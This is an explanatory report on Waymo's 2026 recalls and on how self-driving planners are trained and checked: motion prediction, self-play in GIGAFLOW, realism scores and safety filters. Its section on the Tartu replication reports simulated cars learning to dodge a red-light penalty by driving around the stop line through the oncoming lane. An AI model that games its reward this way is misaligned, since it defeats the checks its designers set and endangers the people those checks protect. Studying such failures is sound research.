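| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police directing traffic |

The road block on Interstate 280 was a "traffic break", which the California Highway Patrol uses to clear a stretch of freeway without closing it. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where a crew can remove debris or deal with an accident.

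On 6 November the Highway Patrol was clearing debris. In a video that Freedom Bunker describes, a Waymo drives quickly past the waiting vehicles and tries to overtake the patrol cars, briefly signalling a turn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it briefly used the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

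The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV reached this view despite the corrective actions already in place. The DMV's freeway ban covers both testing and passenger service and has no end date. Before returning to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

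Waymo intended its 6 November restriction to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three cars entered such lanes three days later, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo then added further limits, which reached the whole fleet by 11 November. As of 30 November, it had no permanent repair for the fault and was instead keeping its cars off freeways.

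The second recall stems from a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the intersection looked clear, the Waymo moved forward without a signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo began updating the software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It says it knows of no other crash with this cause.

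### What an instruction adds to a prediction

A correct prediction of the patrol car's movement could have made passing it look safe. Suppose the patrol car is in the leftmost of four lanes, travelling at 10 metres per second and drifting right at 1.5 metres per second. A robotaxi in the rightmost lane is 20 metres behind and travelling at 20 metres per second. It needs 3 seconds to gain the roughly 30 metres required to get clear. In that time the patrol car drifts 4.5 metres, little more than the width of one lane. That leaves about one empty lane between the two cars, so a planner that only avoided collisions would pass.

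Human drivers stay behind the patrol car because they understand its weaving and lights as an order, and they treat the empty road ahead of it as closed. They also treat a lane blocked by cones as closed. Such a lane often has no traffic, so a planner that favors open space may rate it as the safest part of the freeway.

A predictor like MotionLM can estimate what a patrol car will do if the robotaxi tries to pass it, but officers' reactions would be hard to learn from recordings. Human drivers very rarely try to pass, so few recordings show an officer swerving to block someone. Recordings do show other drivers staying behind the patrol car, and a planner trained by imitation could learn to do the same without any concept of police authority. It would need enough examples to distinguish a traffic break from an ordinary slow queue, which drivers may overtake.

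An officer's hand signal also has to outlast the moment when the car sees it. Let $b_t$ be the probability that a stop signal still applies $t$ seconds after the officer disappears from view, and $h$ the chance in any second that the officer waves the car on. If the car learns nothing else in the meantime,

$$b_t = (1-h)^t$$

If an officer holds each line of traffic for 20 seconds on average, the chance $h$ that the signal changes in any given second is about 0.05. After the officer has been out of view for 4 seconds, the probability that the stop signal still applies is $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent. The car should wait until it can see the officer again. The crossing traffic that blocks its view is further evidence that another line of vehicles has the right of way.

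Waiting forever would be wrong too, since the officer may have left. After a minute the formula gives only 5 per cent, and the car needs some other way to decide, such as asking remote staff. The formula also covers only the instruction, and even a driver with permission to go should look out for vehicles behind an obstruction.

Like Uber's software in the Tempe crash, which kept discarding a pedestrian's past positions, Waymo's threw away information that was still valid.

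### Which part of the software was at fault

No source attributes any of these events to the motion predictor. Waymo's explanations point to planning and to scene understanding, which includes recognising what kind of situation the car is in. Zoox's 2025 filing, by contrast, cited an overconfident prediction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for its software's errors at the freeway closures in May. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, which is a planning fault, or it did not recognise the construction zone, which is a fault in scene understanding. Waymo joined the two with "and/or", so both may have contributed, and it is unclear how often each occurred.

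Waymo has said less about the closures in the autumn. The company refers only to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Tiền Phong writes that the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, which would be a failure of scene understanding. The mention of patrol vehicles suggests that Waymo's count of eight incidents includes the traffic break, but nobody has published a specific cause for that incident.

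The hand-signal fault has the clearest explanation. The car recognised the officer's signal and followed it, but the software did not retain the instruction while the officer was out of view.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a similar mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. The cars responded to the instruction to stop, as they did at the intersection, but did not wait for it to end.

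These categories may not match the software closely. Waymo uses one large model for both prediction and planning, so a single network could misread a scene and base both its predictions and its plan on that misreading. Outsiders can infer little about what the network had learned or what its training data lacked from a filing that gives the cause as "failing to recognize" a zone.

### Whether more recordings would help

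Waymo's failures in closed lanes are rare relative to how much it drives. The company provides over half a million trips a week, or nearly 3 million between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven incidents occurred in that time, about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips use only surface streets.

The count is also higher than the number of different scenes the cars failed in, because three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame on the same night. Their recordings would show much the same cones.

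Large archives of human driving may contain few useful examples. Waymo's scaling study probably used mostly city driving, where there are no traffic breaks. Its data covered 5.6 million miles, so an event that happens once every 10 million miles would more likely than not be missing from it.

A single recording of a traffic break can provide more than one training example, because every driver waiting behind the patrol cars demonstrates what to do. Waymo's researchers found that a network can learn about its own driving from the paths of others. However, examples from fifty waiting drivers would still cover only one traffic break, on one road and in one kind of light.

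These scenes also differ from place to place. Hogan writes that he did not know what a traffic break was when he moved to California, and that one may confuse drivers from other states. Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A police officer or a city worker may direct traffic, using a bare hand, a whistle or a torch. Local examples may therefore matter more than the amount of data, as they did for predictors in the *UniTraj* experiments, although those experiments did not test gestures or closures.

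Developers can create some of the missing examples. Paoletto notes that Waymo already runs trials on closed courses before it enters a new city. On such a course, actors could direct a car with five gestures in four kinds of light, from five positions and with three levels of obstruction. That makes 300 combinations, which might take years to collect on public roads.

Simulation suits the hand-signal fault particularly well. Engineers could take a recording in which an officer holds traffic and insert a lorry that hides the officer for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The correct response would still be to stay stopped, so one recording would provide many tests of whether the car retains the signal. The simulated images have to show the officer's arms realistically.

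Both methods depend on engineers knowing which scenes to create. They could have missed the combination of an officer, crossing traffic and a hidden vehicle before May 2026, but they knew about cones on freeways after that, and the cars still drove past cones in the autumn. Waymo has not said whether the new closures differed from the ones it had prepared for, so it isn't clear whether the summer's update lacked examples or failed for another reason.

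Some of the difficulty lies in deciding what a robotaxi should do, rather than in a lack of data. Hogan asks how one should respond if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. A company and its regulators have to make these decisions, although recordings can show how human drivers act in such cases. AutoSpies reports that, before the recall became public, Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

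Police and road authorities could also send details of planned closures and traffic breaks directly to the fleet, so that cars would have less need to recognise the cones. This would not help with an officer who steps into an intersection after a crash.

### The fleet's safety record

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such a figure compares two rates:

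$$\text{reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{Waymo crashes}\,/\,\text{Waymo miles}}{\text{human crashes}\,/\,\text{human miles}}$$

If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95 per cent reduction means that Waymo's cars had five. Because chance affects such a small count, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.6 and 11.7 crashes. The true reduction could therefore be between 88 and 98 per cent, which would still be a very large benefit.

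The result also depends on the human benchmark. A fair benchmark uses similar roads and the same definition of a serious crash. Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable because human drivers don't report many of them.

The 95 per cent figure is the company's own claim. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year. Both can be true because the fleet grew. For example, four times the miles at three quarters of the crash rate would produce three times the crashes. The falling rate counts against the idea that more crashes mean worse driving, though it does not by itself show that the cars are safer than people.

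A fleet can have an excellent average crash rate and still be much worse than human drivers at one kind of scene. The rates in this invented example are serious crashes per million miles.

| Kind of driving | Share of miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99.99% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Closed roads and police directing traffic | 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| All driving | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

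In the second row's scenes, the robotaxis are a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers, yet they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall. Making them as safe as people in those scenes would lower their overall serious-crash rate only from 0.05 to 0.04.

None of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision, so they do not affect the crash statistics, but they still put people at risk. If each incursion had a 1 per cent chance of hitting a worker, the chance of at least one crash would be about 10 per cent in 11 incursions and 63 per cent in 100. The fleet's record is also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where Waymo has carried passengers only since late 2025 and has paused service twice.

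The failures repeat because every car runs much the same software, and because fixes do not always work. In November, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update for school buses had failed, since most of the violations it was examining happened after the update. Failures at freeway closures also continued after an attempted fix.

California's response fits this uneven record. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's driverless operations, so it could ban Waymo from freeways and let it keep operating on surface streets. If the cars are much safer than human drivers on surface streets, taking them off every road would probably have led to more injuries.

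## GIGAFLOW and learning to drive without human recordings

Recordings of rare scenes are hard to collect, and adding more ordinary driving data helps less and less. Researchers at Apple tried doing without recordings. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which a neural network learned to drive by trial and error among copies of itself. The network never trained on human driving, yet it beat the best earlier planners on three public benchmarks. This result is the strongest challenge so far to the view that a self-driving car must learn from large amounts of human data.

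### Training by reward alone

GIGAFLOW places 1 to 150 road users at random positions on a map and gives each a series of destinations. One network, called the policy, controls them all. For each road user, it receives the positions and speeds of others nearby but not their destinations, and every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in acceleration and turning. The policy doesn't output predictions of other road users' paths, so whatever it learns about those paths is implicit in its choices.

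Each road user collects a reward, which is a sum of nine terms. It gains 1 point for reaching a waypoint and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and so on. The simulator draws many of the weights at random for each road user. The collision penalty, for example, is

$$\alpha + 0.1\,v$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. Suppose a driver at 10 metres per second can reach a waypoint only through a tight gap, with a 30 per cent chance of a collision. If $\alpha$ is 0, the expected reward for trying is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so trying pays. If $\alpha$ is 3, it is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the driver does better to stay back. The policy receives its own weights as an input, so a single network learns both styles. It doesn't receive other drivers' weights and has to cope with cautious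 and reckless neighbours alike.

A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a road user will collect from a given situation. If the estimate is 2.0 points and a merge brings 2.6, training makes merging more probable in similar situations. If the merge brings 2.0, there is almost nothing to learn. GIGAFLOW discards such moments, about 80 per cent of the total, and a simulator can replace them with very little computation.

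The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, well over 150 times the driving time in Waymo's scaling study. It took under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000 in computing.

### What the scores measure

| Test | Best earlier result | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, reactive (score) | 92.2 | 93.8 |
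| CARLA Longest6 (driving score) | 83 | 92 |
| CARLA LAV (driving score) | 94 | 99 |
| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 4.6% | 0.4% |

CARLA is a simulator with artificial towns, and Waymax replays scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used the same network in all the tests, without further training. They examined its 187 collisions in Waymax and judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others involved simulated cars swerving into it or scenes that began with two road users overlapping.

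In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the car-following formula IDM controlled the other vehicles. Their starting positions came from the recordings, as did the paths they followed in Waymax. The paper's claim that the policy drove "amidst recorded human drivers" therefore overstates how much human driving was involved. Pedestrians in nuPlan repeated their recorded movements and could not react.

In a long simulation, GIGAFLOW's cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, with every other driver a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison has a similar limit, because the simulation only measured how safely the copies drive among one another.

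### Human input without human driving

GIGAFLOW still relied on a good deal of human work. Training used 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, whose roads people had designed. Researchers chose the reward terms and the range of each weight. They capped red lights at ten seconds, because a policy that values early rewards more than late ones might otherwise learn to run them. They made some simulated drivers brake without warning or fail to notice other vehicles. They also watched videos of crashes to find bugs in the simulator. Two of the three benchmarks used human recordings. The policy received positions directly, so a real car would still need perception software, which usually learns from human-labelled data.

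In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu found out how much the reward design matters. They trained policies in a similar way to GIGAFLOW on a map of Tartu. Their better-known design, a transformer, had driving scores of 29, 17 and 23 on the three CARLA test sets, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93, 99 and 92. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians roughly as often as GIGAFLOW did, but lost many points by breaking traffic rules.

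The GIGAFLOW simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators defined a violation differently. The team deliberately set no penalty for passing a stop sign, and the cars usually stopped there only when another vehicle was coming.

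This was only a loose replication. The networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, trained on far less driving, and had never trained on CARLA's maps. But imitation would be unlikely to produce the detour around the stop line, because human drivers almost never do it. Self-play doesn't need recordings of human driving, so developers have to specify which behaviors are wrong.

### Conventions that people do not share

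A population of copies can agree on habits that work perfectly among themselves and fail with everybody else. Suppose two drivers meet head-on on a narrow road without markings. Each swerves to the right with probability $p$, and they collide if one swerves right and the other left. Among copies, the chance of a collision is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is zero when $p$ is 1 and also when $p$ is 0. Both habits earn the same reward, so training may settle on either. If people swerve right 99 per cent of the time, a car that always swerves right will collide with them in 1 per cent of meetings, and one that always swerves left in 99 per cent.

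GIGAFLOW's reward for following the lane direction determines which side of the road to drive on, but not who goes first at a bottleneck, how small a gap is polite, or what a driver's hesitation means.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this problem by running planners in several kinds of simulated traffic. They trained their self-play planner with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The table gives scores out of 100 on their 1,000 highly interactive scenes.

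| Planner | Among self-play drivers | Among IDM drivers | Among SMART drivers | Among replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART (imitation) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play as backup | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The self-play and imitation-trained planners each did best among the kind of drivers they had learned from, self-play drivers and recorded people respectively. Self-play's large lead over imitation almost disappeared in the last column, where the other road users were replayed from recordings. Part of that drop may be unfair to self-play, because replayed road users never yield and an assertive car depends on others yielding.

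More training did not solve the problem. Over 100 billion training steps, the self-play planner's collision rate stayed near zero when copies of it drove the other cars. When IDM drove them, the rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily. A more detailed reward widened the gap between the two rates.

Distelzweig and colleagues did not test GIGAFLOW's policy, so these results do not apply to it directly. They credit GIGAFLOW's random reward weights with narrowing the gap, because the policy is exposed to many driving styles in training. However, engineers chose the range of those weights, and real people may behave in ways that the range does not cover.

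### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another remedy is to penalise the policy for straying too far from what people do. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) introduced this to driving on a small scale, with 200 scenes. The resulting policies coordinated better with replayed human drivers, but the simulator was too slow to test how much human data the method needs.

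A faster simulator made that test possible. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small network, the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. They then train a new policy by self-play and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, D(\text{anchor}\,\|\,\text{policy})$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ falls as the policy earns more reward, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' action probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor yields at a merge with probability 0.9. A policy that yields with probability 0.5 has a divergence of

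$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$$

and one that yields with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 1.76. The policy can still depart from the anchor where doing so prevents enough collisions. This matters because an anchor trained on very little data drives badly on its own.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART trained on Waymo's full public dataset. This anchor models human driving better, but running such a large model at every step is slow. The 2026 study ran its policies for 20 times as many simulated steps as *SPACeR* did.

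*TerraZero* (2026) argues that such penalties stop self-play from freely exploring behaviour beyond the recordings. This objection is strongest in emergencies. If recorded drivers never swerve onto an empty verge, the penalties strongly discourage that move, even when it may be the only way to avoid a crash.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

The middle course starts with human data and uses trial and error to improve on it. Engineers first train a network to imitate recorded drivers. The network then drives in simulation, where training raises the probability of actions that earn more reward than expected. Because imitation comes first, the network already has human habits such as stopping at red lights and doesn't have to discover them from a reward.

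The second stage trains the network in situations that recordings rarely contain. If the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, where human drivers rarely are, the imitating network may give steering back a probability of only 0.4. In simulation, cars that steer back keep collecting reward, while cars that carry on hit the kerb, so training raises the probability of steering back. This directly addresses the compounding errors of imitation-trained planners. A penalty like the one above can keep the network's driving humanlike during this training.

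Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining large-scale self-play with recorded scenarios. Cornelisse and colleagues note that hybrids of imitation and reinforcement learning typically still depend on extensive human driving data. Combining self-play with recordings therefore changes the purpose of the data more than the amount a developer needs.

### Simulated people are predictors too

When a car practises in simulation, something has to control the other road users. Replayed recordings cannot react, IDM reacts in only a few ways, and copies of the car's own policy may have conventions of their own. Developers who want traffic that reacts as people do therefore use a learned motion predictor. They sample a movement for each road user, let the car move, and sample again from the new situation. MotionLM and SMART can work this way because they produce motion one step at a time.

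The simulated drivers then reproduce the predictor's errors. Suppose a car can push into a lane or wait. Pushing in gains 1 point if the other driver yields and loses 10 if not, and waiting gains nothing. Real drivers yield 70 per cent of the time, but simulated ones yield 95 per cent. In simulation, pushing in gains an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so training teaches the car to do it. On the road, the average would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points.

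Testing in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake, because it would show a crash in 5 per cent of such manoeuvres instead of 30. Reinforcement learning makes such errors more damaging because it favours whatever earns reward, including moves that work only because the simulated people are too accommodating. The car may also try moves that no recorded driver made, and the predictor has little basis for predicting how people would respond to them.

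### How Waymo scores realism

Waymo set up a public competition to measure how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Entrants receive about a second of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes a winning entry.

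The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, based on the simulations. If the real driver was travelling at 8 metres per second at some moment and 16 of the 32 simulated versions were in the same narrow speed range, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.5. If only two were, it gets about 0.06. The challenge does this for nine measures covering speed and turning, distances and collisions, and position on the road. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), it combines them into a weighted score between 0 and 1, in which collisions count more than most other measures.

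Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report these scores under the 2023 rules:

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everybody stands still | 0.50 |
| Wayformer | 0.58 |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.62 |
| Best entry in the comparison | 0.66 |
| The recorded behaviour itself | 0.72 |

GIGAFLOW's result is impressive for a policy that had never trained on human driving, but even traffic in which nobody moves scores 0.50 (first row), because stationary cars seldom hit anything or leave the road. Adding random noise of about a centimetre to GIGAFLOW's positions raised its score by two points, since recorded positions are noisy too. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses explicit models of driving instead of learned ones, scored 0.653 on the 2024 challenge. Scores from different years are not comparable, because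 Waymo has changed the rules.

A high score also doesn't show that simulated people respond correctly when the car does something new, which is what developers most need from them. A recording shows only how people responded to what the car did at the time, so simulated drivers could match the recordings closely and still yield far too often to a car that pushes in. Eight-second scenes also contain few of the rare events that cause serious crashes.

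Self-play drivers differ from people most clearly in speed. GIGAFLOW's likelihood for speed was 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recorded behaviour. *TerraTransfer* (2026) likewise found that speed and acceleration were the least human-like aspects of its self-play policy. This matters because people judge whether to cross or pull out partly by how an approaching car is moving.

### Imitation, self-play and a mixture on the same scenes

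Cornelisse and colleagues compared three kinds of training on 10,000 Waymo scenes that none of the policies had trained on. In one test, the policy drove among road users replayed from the recordings. In another, it controlled everyone in the scene. The imitation-trained model is SMART with some additional training in simulation, which also aimed to match the recordings.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed people | Collisions among copies | Realism score |
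|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% | not reported |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% | no higher |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more brought little further gain. The policy anchored to this data also had fewer severe crashes. Of its at-fault collisions, 2 per cent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent for the unanchored policy. The unanchored cars reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored ones.

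SMART matched the recordings best but collided more often than the anchored policy. This agrees with the nuPlan results.

Training used more human data than the 30 minutes. Even the policy with no human driving trained in scenes whose maps, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's recordings. The replay test also favours policies trained directly against replayed people, which had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of those scenes but collided more among copies of themselves. A rate of 0.7 per cent in nine-second scenes is roughly one at-fault collision every 20 minutes, in scenes that Waymo picked for their interactions. On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

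The comparison does not include reinforcement learning after imitation, so it cannot show whether it is better to start with human habits or to add them as a restraint. It also provides little evidence about how to predict pedestrians. The anchor learned only from the paths of the recording cars. GIGAFLOW trained small, agile road users as stand-ins for pedestrians, but in the realism test a simple rule, not its policy, moved the pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues gave pedestrians fixed paths, and Distelzweig and colleagues replayed recorded paths. These systems would still have to learn from people whether somebody standing at a kerb will step out.

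## Safety checks that bound what people might do

Planners trained on recordings and planners trained through self-play both rely on predictions about people, some of which will be wrong. To limit the damage, a car can check each plan against everything the people nearby could do within stated limits, as well as against what they will probably do. For a pedestrian at the kerb, this check requires an estimate of how far into the road she could get, but not of how likely she is to step out. The limits are still assumptions about people, and the available methods differ mainly in where those assumptions come from.

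*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) sets out a general theory of such checks. It proposes extending methods that engineers use for aircraft and robots to chatbots and other AI systems. One of its examples is a car driving fast towards a traffic jam. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but a few moments later the car might be unable to stop in time. Safety therefore depends on how the machine's actions and people's responses affect each other over time.

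Without good models of people, engineers have traditionally assumed the worst about them, which makes machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters. Learned models are more realistic, but Bajcsy and Fisac expect them to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances don't rule out very unlikely disasters. In other fields, engineers can aim to guarantee that failure is impossible as long as the stated assumptions hold.

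### Reachable sets and safety filters

A reachable set contains all the positions a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its behaviour. Formally,

$$F_t = \{\,x_t : x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\ u_i \in U \text{ for } i = 0, \ldots, t-1\,\}$$

where $x_i$ is the road user's state at step $i$, $u_i$ its action (such as braking or steering), $f$ the physics that turns one state into the next, and $U$ the set of actions the designers allow for.

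The size of the set depends heavily on $U$. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses reachable sets to find objects that might collide with a car, and assumes accelerations between −3 and 2 metres per second squared. After three seconds, a vehicle within those limits could be up to 13.5 metres behind or 9 metres ahead of where it would be at constant speed. With limits of 10 in each direction, it could be up to 45 metres behind or ahead. According to the paper, bounds of about that size would flag nearly every object as a collision risk.

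*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner built on reachable sets. The car follows a new trajectory only after proving that the trajectory stays clear of everybody's reachable set and leaves a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, available at the next step. If no new trajectory passes, the car performs the fail-safe manoeuvre it proved safe at the previous step. A car that starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre therefore always has one, provided people stay within the assumed limits.

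Staying clear of every position a person could reach is stricter than necessary, because the car can also react as that person moves. A less restrictive method looks for states from which the car can always escape:

$$\Omega = \{\,z_0 : \exists\,\pi\ \ \forall\,h\ \ \forall\,t \ge 0,\ \ z_t \notin \mathcal{F}\,\}$$

Here $z_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of failures such as collisions, $\pi$ a way for the car to drive, and $h$ any human behaviour within the limits. A situation belongs to $\Omega$ if some way of driving avoids failure whatever people do within those limits.

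A safety filter keeps the car inside such a set. Bajcsy and Fisac describe three parts: a fallback policy that cares only about avoiding failure, a monitor $\Delta$ that checks whether the fallback would still work after the planner's next action, and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule is

$$\phi(z, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(z, a) > 0 \\ \text{the fallback action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

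where $a$ is the action the planner wants.

Suppose the car approaching the traffic jam is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop. The planner proposes holding that speed for another half second, which would carry the car 15 metres. If the jam is 100 metres away, the car would still have 85 metres in which to stop, so the filter allows the plan. If the jam is 88 metres away, only 73 metres would remain, so the filter brakes immediately.

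The planner can be any neural network, however badly trained. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filtered system avoids failure if it starts in a state from which the fallback works, the monitor judges the fallback correctly, and people stay within the assumed limits. The filter treats all behaviour within those limits alike, so it does not need calibrated probabilities, unlike a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability. But if a learned model sets the limits, safety again depends on a prediction.

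### What a following car gains by trusting a prediction

A car following another shows what is at stake in choosing the limits. Both cars travel at 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the lead car may brake at 8, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} = 7.5 + 18.75 - 14.06 \approx 12.2 \text{ metres}$$

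which is its own stopping distance, including the reaction time, minus the lead car's.

If a predictor detects nothing that would make the lead driver brake hard, and the assumed braking is therefore limited to 3 metres per second squared, the lead car would need 37.5 metres to stop and the ego vehicle only 26.25. The cars could then collide only near the start. During the half second before the ego vehicle reacts, the gap shrinks by 0.375 metres and the ego vehicle ends up 1.5 metres per second faster than the lead car. The ego vehicle then brakes harder and matches the lead car's speed in another half second, while the gap shrinks by a further 0.375 metres, so an initial gap of 0.75 metres is enough.

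Relying on the predictor therefore shortens the required gap by more than 11 metres. This matters in dense traffic, where other drivers move into large gaps and a car that requires them may never merge.

If the prediction is wrong and the lead driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a car following 0.75 metres behind hits the lead car after 0.43 seconds, before starting to brake, at a speed difference of about 3.5 metres per second. No sensible developer would allow such a small gap, but a more plausible limit can lead to a worse crash. If the lead driver is assumed to brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the gap is 7.5 metres. If the driver then brakes at 8, the cars collide at a speed difference of about 6.5 metres per second, because the difference has had longer to grow.

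### Widening the limits when people act unexpectedly

A car can trust a model of human behaviour while the model fits and fall back on worst-case limits when it does not. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built a safety filter on this idea. It assumes that a driver meeting the robot car either leads, expecting the other car to adapt, or follows and adapts to it. Drivers tend to choose actions that serve their own goals, such as making progress without crashing. The probability of a series of actions $u$ is

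$$P(u) \propto e^{\beta R(u)}$$

where $R(u)$ is how well those actions serve the driver's goals and $\beta$ is how closely the driver follows the model. The car considers three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20) and updates its belief about them, and about who is leading, as it watches the driver.

For example, suppose yielding is worth 1 point more to a driver than carrying on. The probability of carrying on is about two in a billion if $\beta$ is 20, 27 per cent if $\beta$ is 1 and 48 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.1. The filter ignores behaviour whose overall probability is below 0.001, so it can ignore carrying on only when it assigns nearly all the probability to $\beta$ being 20. If the driver carries on even once, the probability of that value falls to almost zero, and the filter again guards against the driver carrying on.

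Tian and colleagues simulated a car joining a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway. The table gives the average number of time steps per encounter in which the filter overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case limits | Roundabout, adaptive limits | Highway, worst-case limits | Highway, adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
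| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive filter intervened far less often than the worst-case filter when drivers followed the model, but behaved almost exactly like it when drivers were distracted. Neither filter allowed any collisions, but each result comes from only 20 encounters, so the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

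Two further tests in the roundabout show that tracking confidence and accounting for drivers' responses to the robot car both mattered. A version that always treated its model as reliable had a collision rate of 25 per cent with distracted drivers. Another version tracked its confidence but modelled drivers as ignoring the robot car. It never collided, but it overrode the planner 24.7 times per encounter with a cooperative driver, slightly more than the worst-case filter did. Its confidence stayed low because its model did not account for drivers making room.

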